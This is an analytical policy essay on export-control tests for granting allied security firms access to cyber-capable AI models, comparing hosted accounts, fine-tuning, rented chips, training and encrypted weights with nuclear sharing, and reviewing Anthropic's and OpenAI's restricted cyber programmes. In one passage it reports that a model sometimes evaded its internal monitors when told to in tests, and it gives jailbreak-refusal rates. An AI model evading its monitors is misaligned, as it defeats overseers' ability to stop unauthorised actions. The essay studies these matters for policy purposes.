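A nuclear supplier can station a bomb abroad, train an ally's crews or hand over the code, and the transfer occurs at a different step under each of the two readings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US developer faces a similar choice among the five grants of access it is considering for the security company in the allied state.

The table applies the tests for release and making available to weights and technical information, because those tests concern an item. The tests for assistance, authorised use and preparation concern what the partner can do, in this case find and exploit weaknesses in networks.

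| Grant | Movement or release | Making available | Assistance | Authorised use | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hosted account | No | No | Only if the answers help it build tools of its own | Yes | No, use starts at once |
| (b) Hosted fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the altered model is ready |
| (c) Rented chips | Not of the developer's model; the partner takes its own new weights away | Only of the chips | Yes | Only of the chips | Yes |
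| (d) Course | Only if the lessons reveal controlled technology | Only if they offer such technology | Yes | No | Yes |
| (e) Encrypted weights, key withheld | Moved, but not revealed | Probably not | Arguable | No | Yes |

Every grant is a transfer under at least one test, and none is a transfer under all five.

### Accounts, chips and courses

The hosted account shows the difference between release and authorised use. The partner receives answers but no copy of the model, so on the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion nothing has been released. The best objection to the release test is that it doesn't cover this kind of access, even though the partner's staff can use the model without limit.

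The authorised-use test covers the partner's account, but it also covers much ordinary cloud software, such as an online spreadsheet that a foreign customer uses on a US server. After the June letters, Mayer Brown warned that any company selling AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment, particularly if its tools look for software vulnerabilities. A government could limit the test to models above a capability threshold, but the US control list has no such threshold. Access is also hard to define, and WilmerHale points out that BIS's November rule on remote access doesn't define the term.

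The making-available test has its own problem, because its result depends on what the partner must be able to reach. If the partner must be able to reach the weights, the test does not cover the partner's account, and neither does the release test. If access to the model's functions is enough, the test covers the same cloud software as the authorised-use test, as well as every account that nobody has logged in to.

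Hosted fine-tuning differs from the plain account because the developer's servers build something for the partner. This is preparation and assistance until the job finishes, after which the partner can also use the altered model. An official who cares only about use would treat (a) and (b) alike.

Neither the rented chips nor the course counts as a transfer under the authorised-use test, because the developer never permits the partner to use its model. Yet the partner keeps the new weights or the new skills indefinitely. A government that relied on this test alone would miss these two grants, which it cannot undo, while controlling the ones that are easiest to undo.

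The assistance test covers both the chips and the lessons, but the chips could also train a weather model and the lessons could help a bank protect itself. Lawmakers usually narrow this test by purpose or by recipient. BIS's November rule narrows it by recipient, so the allied partner could normally still rent chips for its own work.

Preparation is similarly too broad a test, since a sales demonstration and an afternoon of staff training both prepare a customer for use. It is also too narrow, because a partner can open an account and start work the same morning without any preparation.

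### The locked copy

Grant (e) is the closest match to a locked bomb at an ally's air base. In both cases, a complete copy of the dangerous thing is in the ally's country, and its owner keeps the code that unlocks it. But the developer could set up the grant in several ways, and the test results depend on the setup. The export column is based on the assumption that weights count as technology or software.

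| Arrangement | Closest nuclear case | Export under US rules? | Partner's power to use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy sits idle and the key stays in the United States | Locked bomb in a vault | No, if the conditions of the encryption rule hold | None |
| A secure enclave runs the model, and the developer approves each session | Code released for one mission | Probably | During the session |
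| The enclave may run for 30 days without contacting the developer | Code delegated in advance, with a time limit | Probably | For 30 days |
| The developer gives the partner the key | Bomb and code handed over | Yes | Permanent |

In the first arrangement, the partner's own staff look after the server. The nuclear equivalent is a locked bomb guarded by the ally's soldiers. This is most naturally a transfer of the weapon, because the ally then holds nuclear material that it might extract even without the code. But a partner without the key cannot get any weights out of a well-encrypted file, so the idle copy is harder to count as a transfer than the bomb is.

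The developer still takes on a new risk, because it now has to protect a very small secret. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model as 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, and a company has some chance of noticing when that much data leaves its network. A typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. If somebody leaks the key, the partner can decrypt the copy of the weights it already holds.

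The developer also cannot reliably take the copy back the way the United States can fly its bombs home and count them, because nobody can count the copies of a file. The developer must therefore guard the key for as long as the model would be dangerous if misused.

Once an enclave runs the model, the partner can do what it could do with a hosted account. The two are equivalent under the authorised-use test but probably not under US export law, because readable weights now exist on a machine abroad. The distinction is reasonable because a dishonest account holder can misuse only the model's answers. A dishonest host can take its time attacking the machine in its own building, and it gets the whole model if the attack succeeds.

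Current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, which Charnock and colleagues mention as an obstacle to using them at scale. The requirement helps a developer that wants to keep control, because the developer can refuse any session. But a partner defending real networks would lose the model whenever the connection failed, so it might ask for the 30-day arrangement instead. The developer could not then withdraw permission until the period ended, so on the view that control means ability, control would have passed to the partner for those 30 days.

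Much also depends on what the enclave reports to the developer. If the developer sees the queries, it can block a particular request, as it can with a hosted account, but if the partner insists on keeping them secret, the developer can only stop the model altogether.

Developers already use part of this technology internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encrypting saved copies among the company's precautions while developing GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong cyber capabilities that it released in September. But the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described offer hosted use, not copies, whether encrypted or unencrypted.

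### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best for permission. The United States can refuse to send the code, just as a developer can close an account or decline a session. This can happen quickly, as when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide within hours of the June letters.

In one respect the developer keeps more control than the owner of a bomb. Once an allied pilot has taken off with an armed bomb, the United States presumably cannot stop the attack, whereas a hosted model needs the developer's servers at every step. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and the monitors can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. They are not fully dependable, since in tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

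A developer can also divide permission more finely than a code that arms a bomb, for example by helping one customer repair flaws and another exploit them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under its normal safeguards and 2.0% under the lower of two levels of special access. A specialised version, available at the higher level, complied with 95.0%. These figures don't measure how often the models' help worked.

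The comparison fails because the argument that nuclear sharing is permitted in peacetime depends on the ally not yet having any power to use the bombs, whereas a customer can use a hosted model from the first day. Applied consistently, the authorised-use reading permits American bombs in Belgium but counts an ordinary AI account as a transfer. NATO governments rely on that reading because it keeps the meaning of transfer narrow, but applying it to hosted software makes the meaning very broad.

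A partner's results also outlast its permission to use the model. By June 2026 the first partners in Anthropic's restricted programme for its Mythos Preview model had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Closing their accounts would not erase those findings, which are useful to defenders and, until someone fixes the software, to attackers. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had begun letting partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under responsible-disclosure norms.

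Skills persist in both cases, but they are more useful to an AI user. A pilot trained to drop a nuclear bomb can do little with that skill without a bomb, while an engineer who has learned to find flaws with one model can do the same with another. A partner that has distilled the first model may also have a partial substitute of its own. If the United States withdraws its bombs, the ally has roughly the capability it started with, whereas a developer that closes an account only prevents further use.

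### Who gets Anthropic's restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet the company's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

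On 6 October Anthropic widened a separate scheme to cover its Mythos models and moved existing Glasswing members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers, which differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
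| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks), building exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic verifies every applicant's identity. For the two higher tiers, it also requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, and staff review automated safety flags, although some organisations have an exemption.

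The security company in the allied state would probably apply for Red Team Access. It would need proof of competence, such as a recognised testing accreditation. The published conditions don't mention nationality, so its engineers' mix of nationalities would not by itself count against it. But approval for a tier covers only work on the company's own systems, and it wants to test its customers' networks.

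For that it would need a second approval, as a "managed service". Its own staff would operate the model, and customers would receive only finished work that the staff had reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic's rule resembles the authorised-use test, because customers may receive the model's results but may not use the model themselves.

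Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Carelessness carries a smaller penalty. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds the user limit of a higher tier loses its special access until it is back within the limit.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The arrangement closely resembles an export licence, since it has a named recipient, a stated use, security conditions and a ban on passing the access on. But a refused applicant has no statute to invoke and can only apply again after seven days. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has made AI companies a new centre of power, because they help decide which defenders get the most advanced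 capabilities.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI rates Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that the model, given suitable tools, can find new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turn them into attacks without step-by-step human direction. The company said on 1 September that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber functions first, followed by customers of Daybreak Blue, the lower level of its special-access programme.

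By the end of November that expansion was still limited. According to OpenAI's programme guide, Blue customers get Astra with its standard safeguards unless their organisation is also approved for the higher level, Daybreak Red. For a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they need Red. With a few exceptions, Red is open only to organisations.

The most capable version, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is restricted further. OpenAI announced it on 5 November, having trained it to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. At first, only Red customers with separate approval can use it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, API requests must by default come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do.

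OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and forbids customers from reselling access or building it into products for others. It refers companies with such products to a separate partner programme. The allied company's engineers could probably test a consenting customer's network themselves, though OpenAI's ban on "customer-facing workflows" leaves some doubt.

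The guide is less clear than Anthropic's about how access ends. It sets out no procedure for withdrawing approval, but says that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee access. It also says that OpenAI will remove an older cyber model from its API on 1 February 2027.

Both companies control who has permission to use a capability, but this does not fully control who is able to use it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have stopped some of the rest. Still, a user without approval may sometimes get help that the programme reserves for approved users, and it is unclear how the authorised-use test applies to such a user.

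### How much the grant adds

None of the five tests measures how much a grant matters. An account for a model that is no better than free alternatives is authorised use, just like an account for the best model in the world. A further test would ask how much more the partner can do with the grant than without it:

added capability = success rate with the grant − success rate with the best alternative

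Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot said it would publish. Their figures, as summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, allow a rough calculation of how much a closed model would add. On the simulated 32-step corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A closed model would therefore raise the success rate by 50 or 60 percentage points. In another test, the most capable closed models ran code of their own choosing on the target in an average of 20 out of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did so in none, a difference of about 49 points.

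However, ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. The testers had also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

These figures also don't measure what this partner would gain, because the models worked without its engineers. A proper trial would randomly divide people with similar skills into two groups. One would use the best tools the partner could get without the grant, and the other would also have the granted access, under the same safeguards the partner would face. Both would look for planted flaws in the same test networks, and the researchers would compare the groups' success, time and cost.

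The researchers could then close the accounts and test both groups again. Suppose engineers find 30% of the flaws without the grant, 80% with a hosted account and 45% after losing it. The account added 50 percentage points, of which 15 remain. If a course permanently raised another group from 30% to 55%, it would add only 25 points, but all of them would remain. For export control, the remaining gain may matter most because officials cannot reverse it later.

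The result would depend on which tasks are tested. OpenAI found that its specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but did worse in a test of finding flaws and writing reports on them. A regulator would have to decide which of these tasks counts.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that's right, a trial could be out of date before a licence based on it expires. A developer would also struggle to know in advance whether it needed a licence, since the answer could change whenever a competitor published a model. BIS's chip threshold is crude, but a seller can tell from a data sheet whether a chip meets it.

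Competition between suppliers creates a more basic problem. If two US developers offer equally good models, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, because the partner could use the other. Officials who accepted both arguments would require a license for neither, and the partner would gain the whole capability. They could avoid this by comparing each model with what the partner could get if every US developer refused, but they would then have to guess what developers in other countries would do.

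Added capability would therefore work better as a reason for granting or refusing a licence than as the test for who needs one. The US Energy Department already uses it this way for nuclear assistance, when it considers whether a country could get comparable help elsewhere.

### The cost of access that can be withdrawn

Revocable access reassures the exporting state but worries the recipient. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, describe access to leading models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. They write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning or contractual remedy when Anthropic disabled its models in June. A hospital or power company that relies on such a model to find security weaknesses could lose part of its defences overnight.

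Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the exposure is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Their paper is also a draft that has not been peer-reviewed. But the June episode happened as they describe it, and allied governments have good reason to plan for another.

Most partners cannot simply build their own leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of these models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. They instead recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, running models on domestic infrastructure, and keeping open models in reserve.

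An encrypted copy of a US model barely reduces an ally's dependence if the key stays in the United States, although running the model at home sounds like grant (e). The ally would have the file and the machines but could still lose the use of the model in an evening. Its access would be secure only if it held the key itself, or a code that the developer could not cancel, and the developer would then have transferred control.

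As a compromise, the US government could promise allied users six months' warning before cutting them off, except in cases of misuse. The promise would have to come from the government, since an export order overrides whatever a developer has agreed with its customers. But such a promise would prevent officials from acting quickly if they discovered that a model was more dangerous than they had thought, which was their stated reason for the June order.

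Open models avoid the problem because nobody can withdraw published weights. Woodward and Rogoyski think this option is more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. An ally that kept Kimi K3 in reserve would have a model that no US official could switch off. The ally would also be relying on a Chinese developer for a tool considerably weaker than the American models it would replace, according to the joint assessment's figures.
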